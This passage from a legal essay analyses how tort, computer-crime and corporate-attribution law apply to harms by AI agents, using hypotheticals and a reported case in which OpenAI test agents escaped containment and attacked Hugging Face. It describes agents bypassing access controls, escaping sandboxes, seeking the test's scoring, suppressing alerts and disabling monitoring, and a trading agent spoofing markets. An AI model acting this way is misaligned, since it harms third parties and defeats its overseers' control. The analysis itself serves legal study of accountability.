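Courts already allow a similar inference under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the classic English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who did not have to explain what the warehouse workers had done wrong. Ramakrishnan thinks claimants need the same help against AI developers because few outsiders have the expertise to testify. Many independent testers used to work for the developers and depend on them for model access.

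Inferring carelessness from an accident is sound only if careful firms rarely have such accidents. Barrels, for example, rarely fall out of well-run warehouses. But models from several developers misbehaved in the test of sixteen models that the Law Commission describes, so an agent's misconduct may be weak evidence that its own developer was careless. A jury that found carelessness from the misconduct alone would come close to imposing strict liability. The inference is weaker still against a deployer, because the fault may lie in a model that it bought. A claimant suing the accounts agent's deployer would do better to show that the agent had access it did not need.

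### Losses of money alone

The break-in injured nobody and damaged no property, but the supplier had to pay investigators and perhaps shut down its systems for a day. Negligence law generally gives no remedy for this kind of pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property.

Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with two American cases. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the people who had hired the boat lost the use of it. They could not recover from the dry dock because they did not own the propeller. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved a company's accounts, and a lender who relied on them lost its money. The lender could not recover for negligence because it had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants.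 Judges have long worried that without such a limit, one careless act could create liability to an indefinite number of people.

The rule can produce odd results. Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. One parrot escapes and talks intelligently about the markets, and a listener loses money by following its advice. The trader owes the listener nothing, even if the loss was foreseeable. Under current law, a developer whose carelessly tested agent defrauds a stranger also owes the stranger nothing.

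The hotel's guests and the trading firm's victims would face the same obstacle, since they too have lost only money. The guests have a contract with the hotel, but it commits them to pay the rate they accepted. Reform in the United States may not help any of them soon. The American Law Institute is drafting principles on civil liability for AI, with Ramakrishnan as one of the two lead authors, but the ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* describes the project as limited to bodily injury and property damage.

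### A duty based on what would be wrong for a human

Ramakrishnan proposes requiring developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a comparable human did them. Other firms in the supply chain might owe narrower duties, in some cases only to avoid gross negligence or recklessness. Ramakrishnan would not abolish the rule on economic loss. A general duty not to help others commit fraud, for example, could expose a programming teacher to lawsuits over a former student's scams.

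Ramakrishnan gives several reasons for treating developers differently from the teacher. They created both the agent and its tendency to misbehave. Many have also promised governments to guard against such behaviour, and people who deal with their agents rely on them to take care. The closest precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which an investment bank's employee defrauded an outsider. New York's highest court allowed a claim for negligent supervision, even though the loss was purely economic, because the bank allegedly knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. A deployer that had seen its agent misbehave would be in a similar position to the bank.

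The proposal would help the supplier most. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, an agent repeatedly enters someone's online database. It causes no damage, but the owner has to spend heavily to understand the threat. A human who did that might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, yet tort law offers the owner no remedy. Under the proposed duty, the owner could recover damages if carelessness had led to the intrusion.

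It would be harder to apply to the trading agent. A human who enters another firm's computers without permission has usually done wrong whatever the reason, but cancelling an order is wrong only if the person meant to cancel it from the start, so the court would have to decide what the imagined human intended. The hotel's guests would gain nothing, because a human manager who kept rates high without any agreement would not have broken the law either.

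### How well existing tort law copes

Herbosch thinks tort law needs refinement rather than an overhaul. The article examines which liability rules would benefit society most and concludes that AI agents raise much the same issues as ordinary products. It finds special difficulties mainly with very complex systems and with systems that mainly benefit people other than the firm that would pay for accidents. Such a firm might use its system too little if it had to bear the full cost of every accident.

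On causation, Herbosch compares AI with medical malpractice. When a doctor treats a patient badly, it may be impossible to know whether good treatment would have worked. Courts have developed ways of dealing with that uncertainty, and they could use them for an opaque agent too. *Acting with AI* (2026) gives this view some indirect support. Although it claims that legal frameworks are "breaking down", it relies on considerations that include control, authorisation, reliance and foreseeability, which it accepts are already familiar to tort law.

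The medical comparison is persuasive on causation, but it does not solve the problem of economic loss, because a negligent doctor causes physical injury. Herbosch points out that only a small share of AI's uses risk physical harm. In many of the others, the claimant will have difficulty establishing a duty at all.

Lawyers in England and Wales have come to a similar conclusion. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports and a senior judge chairs, consulted on a draft legal statement about AI harms in January 2026. It published the final version on 7 July (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, does not bind the courts and covers harm that nobody caused deliberately.

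It considers a developer or deployer highly likely to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. The phrase "of the kind" suggests something like the middle description of the break-in. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the draft accepted that a system's learning could in theory break the chain of causation between a developer and the harm, but predicted that courts would be slow to find that it had.

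The statement should particularly concern deployers. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for uses it could not foresee, which leaves the firms that adapt or deploy the model more exposed. A hospital trust could be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it had taken every reasonable step, because English law does not let it delegate its duty to keep patients safe. When a system is opaque, a court may also draw inferences in the claimant's favour if the deployer failed to keep records that would have explained what happened.

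The supplier would still face a problem in England, where a claim for purely economic harm generally requires the defendant to have assumed some responsibility to the claimant. A&O Shearman also reports that the authors concede courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems without developing the law further.

### Careless and dishonest statements

Courts make an exception to the economic loss rule for people who rely on careless statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death and asked a chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

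Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. It did not need to find that any employee knew what the chatbot had said.

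The decision does not bind other courts, and HSF Kramer notes that no English case has established that an AI tool can make a statement on a company's behalf for this kind of claim. The UK statement predicts that the result will depend on how the chatbot is presented to users. A&O Shearman explains that an English court would probably treat the chatbot's statements as the company's if it appeared to speak with the company's authority. A clear warning that an AI system wrote the answers and that nobody had checked them would make this less likely.

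Deceit, the tort of fraudulent misstatement, does require a guilty state of mind. A human must have known or believed that the statement was false, or been reckless about whether it was true, and must have intended someone to act on it. In the UK authors' view, nobody has to have reviewed the particular message, but people must have been sufficiently involved in setting the system's objectives or deploying it. The company in the Law Commission's example, whose system lied to investors, would probably not be liable in deceit if its managers honestly believed the system was accurate. Investors might still have a claim for negligent misstatement if the company had presented the messages as its own.

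### Intentional torts

Battery, false imprisonment and some other torts require the defendant to have intended a particular result. In American law, a person intends a result if they act to bring it about or know that it is substantially certain to follow. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a chair just as a woman was about to sit down. The Washington Supreme Court held that he could be liable for battery without having meant to hurt her, if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been.

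A deployer that runs an agent on a million tasks might be practically certain that the agent will eventually harm someone. Courts do not usually treat such statistical certainty as intent. If they did, a construction company that knew from experience that large projects cause injuries would commit battery whenever a worker was hurt.

Ramakrishnan describes a shop that uses a "detention bot" to lock the doors on suspected shoplifters. The bot malfunctions and detains an innocent customer. Most courts would not hold the developer liable, even if it had tested the bot carelessly, because false imprisonment requires intent and negligence law does not usually protect against unintended confinement. The shop owner may be more likely to be liable, because someone who installs a machine to detain people arguably intends the detentions and is mistaken only about whether a particular customer deserved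 it.

### Animals with a known history

An old common-law rule about animals comes closer to the situation of a deployer that has had one warning. The keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable for harm from a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind, but only if the keeper already knew of the tendency. Lawyers call this the scienter rule, using "scienter" to mean knowledge of the danger rather than intent to deceive. Its other name, the one-bite rule, is slightly misleading because a dog that repeatedly lunges at visitors can give its owner enough warning without biting anyone. The keeper of a wild animal, such as a tiger, is strictly liable even without warning. Many US states now have separate statutes on dog bites.

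Suppose a court extended the rule to AI agents, and the company's records show that its accounts agent once bypassed a password on one of the company's own folders. A month later, the agent breaks into the supplier's network. If the employee in charge of the agent had seen the record, the company would probably have the knowledge the rule requires. If nobody had read it, the company could argue that it did not know, although some versions of the rule also cover a keeper who had reason to know.

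The supplier would then have to show that the break-in resulted from the same tendency. A dog that chases chickens is not necessarily dangerous to people, and the company could argue that opening a folder on its own system is very different from hacking another firm. The supplier could reply that in both cases the agent ignored an access control to finish its task. The answer depends on how generally the court describes the tendency, which raises the question of foreseeability again.

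The tendency must also be unusual for the animal's kind. If most capable agents sometimes bypass access controls, this one is no more dangerous than the rest. A court would then have to either excuse the company or treat the whole class of agents like wild animals, which would make every deployer strictly liable from the start.

It is unclear what should count as the animal. One dog's bite reveals little about other dogs of its breed, but a thousand companies may be running copies of the same model, and an incident at one of them is evidence about all the copies. An update, however, may change the model's behaviour enough to make the earlier incident irrelevant. Because an agent works quickly, its first incident may also come much sooner than a dog's first bite. An agent that misbehaves in one task out of 10,000 and completes 500 tasks a day will first misbehave after about twenty days on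 average.

The rule would often add little to negligence. After the password incident, a reasonable company would at least restrict the agent's access, and one that changed nothing would be careless. Strict liability would matter mainly to a company that took sensible precautions but whose agent still caused harm. The traditional rule covers physical harm, so a court would also have to extend it to economic loss before the supplier could recover the cost of its investigation.

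## A test case: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The accounts agent and its supplier are hypothetical, but in July 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased model. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous cyber operations, and relied on a closed research environment to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out, and hundreds of them took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July.

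OpenAI had built the model and was running it for its own purposes, so it was also the deployer. No one has alleged that anyone there told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The company with the accounts agent was in a similar position, except that it gave its agent a harmless task.

### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and by misleading the public about those safeguards. That law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance under state law, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property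 of a considerable number of people.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds that the state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it is suing over. The total penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers.

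The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and makes several allegations about what OpenAI knew:

- OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.
- It knew that its models behaved unpredictably and could take destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task.
- In the weeks before the attack, it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems.
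- It has since told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI was at most negligent unless it noticed a warning sign and ignored it, which may be reckless. The state will need internal messages or testimony to show whether OpenAI noticed.

The figure of 80 is also weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI reported it after the attack, and the state itself says some similar incidents came to light only afterwards. If agents escaped in March but nobody noticed until September, that escape could not have served as a warning in July. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) points out that the Guardian's report of the suit does not explain what the 80 incidents were. The state says OpenAI has refused to give it details.

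OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company says that since the attack it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. These steps may persuade a judge that a broad injunction is unnecessary. But Pusateri's point about other labs could hurt OpenAI, because if every major lab had identified the problem before July, the company would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

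Equal carelessness by competitors does not excuse a defendant either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Four nonprofits had also sued OpenAI and its competitors Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies four days earlier, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). That complaint also cites incidents involving Anthropic's models.

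### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint. LASST also uses the Unfair Competition Law, but its claim depends on California's computer-crime statute, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

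LASST must first show that it is entitled to sue, since the agents did not attack it. It says in its complaint that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators and the public about the incident. That may be enough under *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which California's supreme court held that an organisation can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if it diverted staff time to counter a practice that threatened its mission, as long as it did not spend that time on the lawsuit itself.

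The LASST complaint gives dates for some of the warning signs:

| Date in 2026 | What LASST alleges |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents had reached the internet |
| 26 June | Agents took administrator control of an internal software tool |
| 5 July | OpenAI took the compromised tool offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 10–11 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face |

A great deal depends on why OpenAI took the tool offline. If its staff had discovered that agents controlled the tool, they knew about the escape before they restarted the tests. If they thought they were fixing an ordinary fault, the two dates suggest carelessness at most.

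LASST wants court orders instead of damages, including one that would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation through its agents. That order might achieve little, because if another group of agents escaped and OpenAI again learned of it from the victim, the company could argue that it had not knowingly accessed anything. An order to keep agents off the internet during tests would not have this weakness.

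Both cases are at an early stage, and the claims about what OpenAI knew remain allegations.

### Whose intention could make the attack a crime?

The obvious law to apply to a hack is the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. Some of its other offences require only recklessness about the damage, or no fault about it at all, but the access must still be intentional. A victim who sues for compensation after such a break-in must also prove intentional access. The Act expressly rules out civil claims for negligently designed software.

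A prosecutor might start with the engineers who set up the test. They intended the agents to hack only the test's targets, which OpenAI was entitled to attack. The engineers might still have the required intention if they were practically certain that agents would enter someone else's computers, but knowing that escapes sometimes happened would not amount to practical certainty.

A manager who discovered the attack and let it continue would be easier to prosecute, like the manager at the trading firm who understands the pattern of cancelled orders and leaves the agent running. But in its summary of the case, California does not allege that anyone at OpenAI knew of the attack while it was happening. California repeats OpenAI's account that the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, and treats the delay as a sign of "alarming gaps" in monitoring. The delay helps OpenAI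 defend against a charge of intentional hacking, but it also supports the claim that the company's safeguards were inadequate.

LASST's complaint, citing METR, alleges that some of the agents called their conduct "out of scope and unethical" in their reasoning. This is the clearest evidence of awareness, but it would establish OpenAI's intention only if a court attributed the agents' reasoning to the company.

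California's computer-crime statute is somewhat easier to satisfy because it covers knowingly causing access as well as gaining access directly. But LASST still has to show that someone at OpenAI knew the relevant facts. The 2026 California law it cites bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but does not prove what OpenAI knew.

### Three things OpenAI might have known

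OpenAI might have known that the attack on Hugging Face was under way, that agents like these sometimes escape, or that its safeguards were weak. It could have known any one of these without knowing the others. A company might know that agents sometimes escape but reasonably believe that its new safeguards will contain them. Or it might know that its monitoring is poor without having seen any agent try to escape.

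| Claim | What OpenAI must have known | Evidence that could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Federal computer crime | That the attack was under way, or was practically certain to happen, when someone chose to start or continue the tests | Records showing that nobody knew until Hugging Face reported it |
| California computer crime (LASST's suit) | On a narrow reading, that the attack was under way. On a broad one, that escaped agents were already entering outside systems | The same records. On the broad reading, OpenAI would also need to show that staff believed no agents could get out after 5 July |
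| Unfair practice, based on poor safeguards | Nothing specific, though knowledge of escapes or weak safeguards would make the practice look worse | Proof that the safeguards were reasonable given what OpenAI knew or should have known |
| Misleading statements about safeguards | Nothing, if the statements were likely to mislead the public | Proof that the statements were accurate, or too vague for anyone to rely on |
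| Public nuisance | Probably that its testing was hazardous, but not that this attack would happen | Proof that the danger was small, or that OpenAI has since removed it |

The bottom three rows describe the kinds of claim California has emphasised. The leading authority on the statements is *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009). California's supreme court explained that a claim for an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, unlike one for ordinary fraud, does not require that the speaker knew the statement was false. The state could therefore win this part of its case even if OpenAI's executives believed the research environment was secure.

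The nuisance claim is closer to the lead-paint case *People v. ConAgra* (2017). A California appeals court largely upheld a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, knowing it was hazardous. The state did not have to prove the companies knew which houses contained the paint or which children it would poison. By the same reasoning, California could succeed without showing that OpenAI expected an attack on Hugging Face, but it would need better evidence of what OpenAI knew about earlier escapes. California would also have to persuade the court that a risk of future hacking is a public nuisance, which is less obvious than it was for paint already on the walls.

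OpenAI will probably argue that any danger has passed because it has strengthened its safeguards. Boone reports that the state can respond by citing OpenAI's own disclosure, in early October, that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That disclosure cannot show what OpenAI knew in July, but it is relevant to whether a court needs to order changes now.

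OpenAI's best defence to the unfair-practices claim may be that the tests were useful. Under one standard, California courts weigh the harm a practice causes against its benefits, and a developer cannot find out how well a model can hack if filters stop it from trying. That is a good reason to switch off the filters, but it does not excuse weak containment, just as a laboratory with good reason to grow dangerous viruses must still keep them from escaping. OpenAI would have to show that its containment and monitoring were adequate for a model with its filters off.

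To rule on a claim about safeguards, a court still has to decide what a careful lab would have done, which is difficult when, according to OpenAI, every major lab has the same problem. But the court can decide this from test plans, access settings and alert logs, even if no one can explain why the agents chose Hugging Face.

### The European Commission's inquiries

The attack may also have legal consequences in Europe. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

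Some lawyers doubt that the EU's AI Act covers these tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test is no longer in a laboratory once the agents attack other companies over the internet. OpenAI could reply that real-world testing means a trial that a developer chooses to run outside the laboratory, and that it never chose to run one. If that reply succeeded, OpenAI's ignorance of the escape would help keep its test outside the Act.

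## Whether the AI's own information and aims count as the deployer's

If an OpenAI employee had called the attack on Hugging Face unethical while carrying it out, a court could readily treat the company as having known about it. LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents produced such words. Whether those words count against OpenAI depends on the second premise of the deployer's argument, that an AI agent's information and aims are not the deployer's own.

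### How a company comes to know things

A company can know things through imputation. If a legal agent knows a fact that matters to the work the principal assigned, the law generally treats the principal as knowing it too. If a purchasing manager learns that a supplier's goods are stolen, the company is treated as knowing it, even if the manager tells no one. The main exception covers agents acting only for themselves, such as a manager hiding a theft from the company.

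Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful and knew nothing about it. The employer is liable if a delivery driver carelessly hits a pedestrian on the way to a customer, but probably not if the driver had gone off to visit a friend in another town, which lawyers would call a "frolic". US federal courts apply a similar rule to crimes. In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal rebates that one of its managers had arranged, and treated the manager's intent as the railroad's.

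Edelman (2023), in *Direct and Vicarious Liability of Corporations*, distinguishes two ways this kind of rule can work. It can pass an employee's liability on to the company, which requires the employee to be liable. Or it can treat the employee's act and state of mind as the company's own, whether or not the employee is liable. The distinction matters for software because software cannot be liable for anything.

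Sometimes no single employee knows enough to make the company liable. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by handing a teller several cheques for smaller amounts. The bank was required to report cash withdrawals of that size and did not. The trial judge let the jury add together what different employees knew, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction. If their knowledge could not be combined, a bank could avoid liability by dividing up the work so finely that nobody understood the whole.

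This doctrine of collective knowledge could help a prosecutor of the trading firm. Suppose one employee knew that the agent placed very large orders, another knew that almost none of them traded, and a third knew that they always appeared opposite a small order. Together they knew the pattern. But none of them intended to cancel anything, so combining their aims would not produce a guilty one. Some courts will not even combine employees' knowledge when a claim requires scienter. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire* (2004), the Fifth Circuit looked for the state of mind of the individual officials responsible for a company's statements.

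### Why these rules do not reach the AI directly

All these rules require a person whose knowledge or wrongdoing can be attributed to someone else. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* does not count a computer program as a legal agent, so an AI agent has no knowledge that a court could impute in the usual way. Vicarious liability requires someone to have committed a wrong, and a program cannot commit one because it owes no legal duties. As Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency*, tort law provides for tools that somebody controls and people who can be liable, and an AI agent is neither.

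The gap concerns states of mind much more than acts. The trading firm has to pay for whatever its agent buys, because the firm connected the agent to the exchange. Gervais and Nay note that two US statutes, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the E-SIGN Act, recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review. The first also treats a message as received once it enters the recipient's system, even if no individual is aware of it. An American hotel would therefore have received a vendor's notice about minimum room rates even if the notice reached only the hotel's AI agent. But the Intel pension case shows that receiving a notice is not the same as knowing what it says.

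Lawmakers could close this gap without making AI systems legal persons. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of Roman law, under which enslaved people had no legal personality but could do business with a fund that their master had entrusted to them. The master was fully liable for transactions he had ordered and liable for others only up to the value of the fund.

Gervais and Nay think existing doctrine already provides most of the answer. They would apply vicarious liability to AI agents and define the scope of the "employment" by the agent's instructions, so a broader mandate would expose the deployer to more liability. *Acting with AI* applies the limit on that liability, comparing an AI agent that drifts from its task to an employee on a frolic. On either approach, the company with the accounts agent would probably be responsible for the break-in, because the agent was trying to finish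 the company's work. However, both approaches extend vicarious liability to something that cannot commit a tort, and a court would need a reason to do that.

### *Quoine*: what the programmer knew

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. B2C2 traded on it automatically, using software that its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine left the exchange with almost no orders. Boonen's software was set to offer ether, a cryptocurrency, at about 10 bitcoins each in such conditions, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine's own system, which was buying ether for other customers at the best available price, accepted. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. It argued that the buyers had believed they were paying close to the market price, and that B2C2 knew or should have known of their mistake.

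Nobody on either side knew about the trades when the programs made them. If the law considered only what people knew at that moment, anyone who traded by software could exploit other people's mistakes with impunity. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) avoided this result by examining what the programmer knew. The programs were deterministic, meaning they always gave the same response to the same input, and the majority reasoned that such a program generally does only what its programmer wrote it to do.

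The relevant period ran from the programming until the contract, so it covered anyone running the software who learned of the mistake later and let it continue in order to profit. Boonen did not need to have predicted this particular fault. It would have been enough if he had set the price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and intending to take advantage of the mistake. The majority found that he had not, and the trades stood.

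*Quoine* gives little guidance on a system that has learned its own methods. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when a non-deterministic AI makes a contract without any human involvement. But non-determinism is only part of the difficulty. A trained trading agent could be deterministic, always placing the same order in the same market conditions, and its programmer might still have no idea what that order would be. The court in *Quoine* could ask why Boonen chose 10 bitcoins, but nobody at the trading firm chose to bid for 300 oil contracts, so nobody could explain the bid.

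The rule about later knowledge still applies to a learned system. If an engineer discovers in the third week that the agent uses decoy orders but leaves it running for the profits, it doesn't matter that the engineer never programmed the tactic or can't predict which order will be the next decoy.

### Bant: what the firm's system reveals

The legal scholar Elise Bant looks for a company's state of mind in its way of doing business, a theory she calls systems intentionality. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) explains it with the example of a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe all the way through intends to bake a cake. The cook presumably also knows the steps, since carrying them all out correctly without knowing them would be a remarkable coincidence. Using a food processor to beat the eggs changes nothing. If the result is pancakes, the cook may say that something went wrong,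 but has to prove it. That becomes much harder if the cook keeps getting pancakes and still uses the same recipe.

Bant applies the same reasoning to companies. A company intends to operate the system it has adopted, and a court may presume that the company knows the system's critical features unless the company proves a mistake. Whether it also intended a particular result depends on the system as a whole, including its default settings, the steps it leaves out and how the company responded to earlier harm. Bant expressly counts automated tools as such systems. Their settings show what the company preferred, so a court need not search for an employee who had the guilty state of mind.

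The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, considered the theory in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), a case about a college that offered vocational courses funded by government loans. The college had removed safeguards from its enrolment process that protected against the known risk that people would enrol without realising it or in courses that did not suit them. Those students could end up in debt without benefiting from the course. All the judges agreed that the college had acted unconscionably, in breach of a consumer statute that expressly covers "a system of conduct".

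Only some of the judges adopted Bant's theory. According to the extracts in Hearsay's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*, Justice Gordon cited Bant, wrote that "[c]orporations 'think' and act through systems", and inferred the college's intention from the design of its enrolment process. Justice Edelman, who had written the 2023 chapter on corporate liability, reached a similar position through his own reasoning. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts two more judges as supporting Gordon's reasoning. That makes at most four of the seven, and Bant describes the court's endorsement as partial.

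The case also involved software that people understood, since the college had removed the safeguards itself, knowing what they were for. That makes it a poor guide to the trading firm, which told its agent to make money and left it to work out the steps. Bant presumes knowledge because a system is unlikely to work if the company does not understand it, but firms buy learning agents because they work without anyone having to understand each step. Her statement that "code has no autonomy in decision-making" also fits a fixed program better than an agent that chooses its own tactics.

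Her strongest answer is that the decoy orders were repeated for six months. A single day of them might be a mistake, but after that long the firm would have to explain why it had changed nothing. But the true explanation may be that nobody checked. That would be careless, and treating carelessness as an intention to cancel orders would make negligence enough for an offence that Congress limited to deliberate conduct.

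Edelman's version of the theory is stricter in some respects. It applies to a system that a company builds with the authority of its senior people, and covers automated processes to the extent that their actions "arise out of that system". Bant worries that requiring senior authority would let a company deny responsibility for a long-standing informal practice by saying its senior officers never noticed it. Edelman also defines intention as the choice of an end or of a means to it. Foreseeing a result, even as inevitable, can help prove that choice but does not amount to it.

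This definition could help either side in a case against the trading firm. The firm's lawyers would say that it chose profit as an end but never chose decoys as a means. The prosecutor could point out that Edelman would treat the system as if it were a natural person, and that a natural person who used decoys to make money would have chosen them as a means. The result might then depend on whether a tactic no manager approved can "arise out of" a system the managers did approve.

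### Diamantis: part of the company's mind, or its workforce

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed more direct ways to treat an algorithm's decisions as a company's. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) draws on a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers about Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes addresses in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. Diamantis argues by analogy that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing the information on its servers and intending the decisions of its automated systems.

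The analogy is weakest for opaque systems. Otto can look in his notebook whenever he likes, and the philosophers' argument relies on his easy access to it. The trading firm can consult its order records in the same way, but nobody there can look inside the agent and read its strategy. The theory therefore gives more support for attributing a log's contents to the firm than for attributing a neural network's aims to it.

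Treating an agent's information as the deployer's could also attribute too much knowledge to the deployer. An agent may process millions of messages that no employee will read. Suppose a bank used one agent to help both its takeover advisers and its traders. The bank might then be treated as knowing about every planned takeover whenever it traded, even if it had kept the two groups of employees strictly apart. Some statutes also deliberately distinguish between receiving information and being aware of it, and a rule that covered everything on a company's servers would remove that distinction.

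In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Diamantis proposes treating some algorithms as employees for liability purposes. A company would "employ" an algorithm if it had substantial control over it and benefited substantially from it. If the algorithm then caused harm, the company would be liable as though a human employee had done the same thing. This avoids the problem with Otto's notebook, since an employer doesn't need access to its employees' thoughts to be liable for what they do.

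An employer is liable for an employee's spoofing only if the employee intended to cancel the orders, so a court would have to decide whether the AI agent had that intention. It could infer the intention from the agent's pattern of cancellations, which was part of the evidence against Coscia. But because the law doesn't assume that AI agents have mental states, as it does with people, the court would have to decide that the conduct was enough by itself. The firm's control over the agent may also be disputed if it rents the agent from a vendor that can change the underlying model without asking.

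### Gervais and Nay: intent as a tool

Gervais and Nay argue that courts should be willing to take that step. They say legal intent has never simply meant what went on in someone's head. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia landowner signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court made him sell because his words and conduct would have seemed serious to a reasonable buyer. Gervais and Nay conclude that courts use intent to decide which promises are binding, who deserves blame and which risks call for stricter duties. On this view, courts should ask whether treating an AI agent's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the particular rule.

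They offer five factors for deciding:

- how much the system does on its own initiative
- how persistently it pursues a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how opaque it is
- how risky the setting is, with finance as one of their examples

Under the fourth factor, if a firm controls a system but cannot explain what the system did, Gervais and Nay would let a court draw conclusions against the firm or accept weaker evidence from the claimant. This is reasonable when the firm failed to keep records or run tests. It is less fair to a firm that did both and still could not explain the model, because nobody else could have explained it either.

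A system may meet the standard for a civil claim but not for a crime. Gervais and Nay oppose attributing criminal intent to the AI itself, because it cannot deserve blame or experience punishment. They would instead ask whether the people who deployed it consciously took an unjustifiable risk.

The factors have a serious weakness in the trading case. An honest market maker's agent may also act alone, pursue profit persistently, be opaque and work in finance. It may even cancel nearly all its orders. Every factor could apply equally to this agent and to the spoofer, although only the spoofer is misleading the market. The factors may help a court decide whether to attribute an AI's intention to a firm, but the court would first need another way to establish what that intention was.

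Mukherjee and Chang more cautiously propose using an AI's observable behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. Its pursuit of a goal would be a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards a proxy for the standard of care. The guilty state of mind would still belong to a human. But the more of its strategy an agent devises itself, the less its behaviour reveals about what those people wanted.

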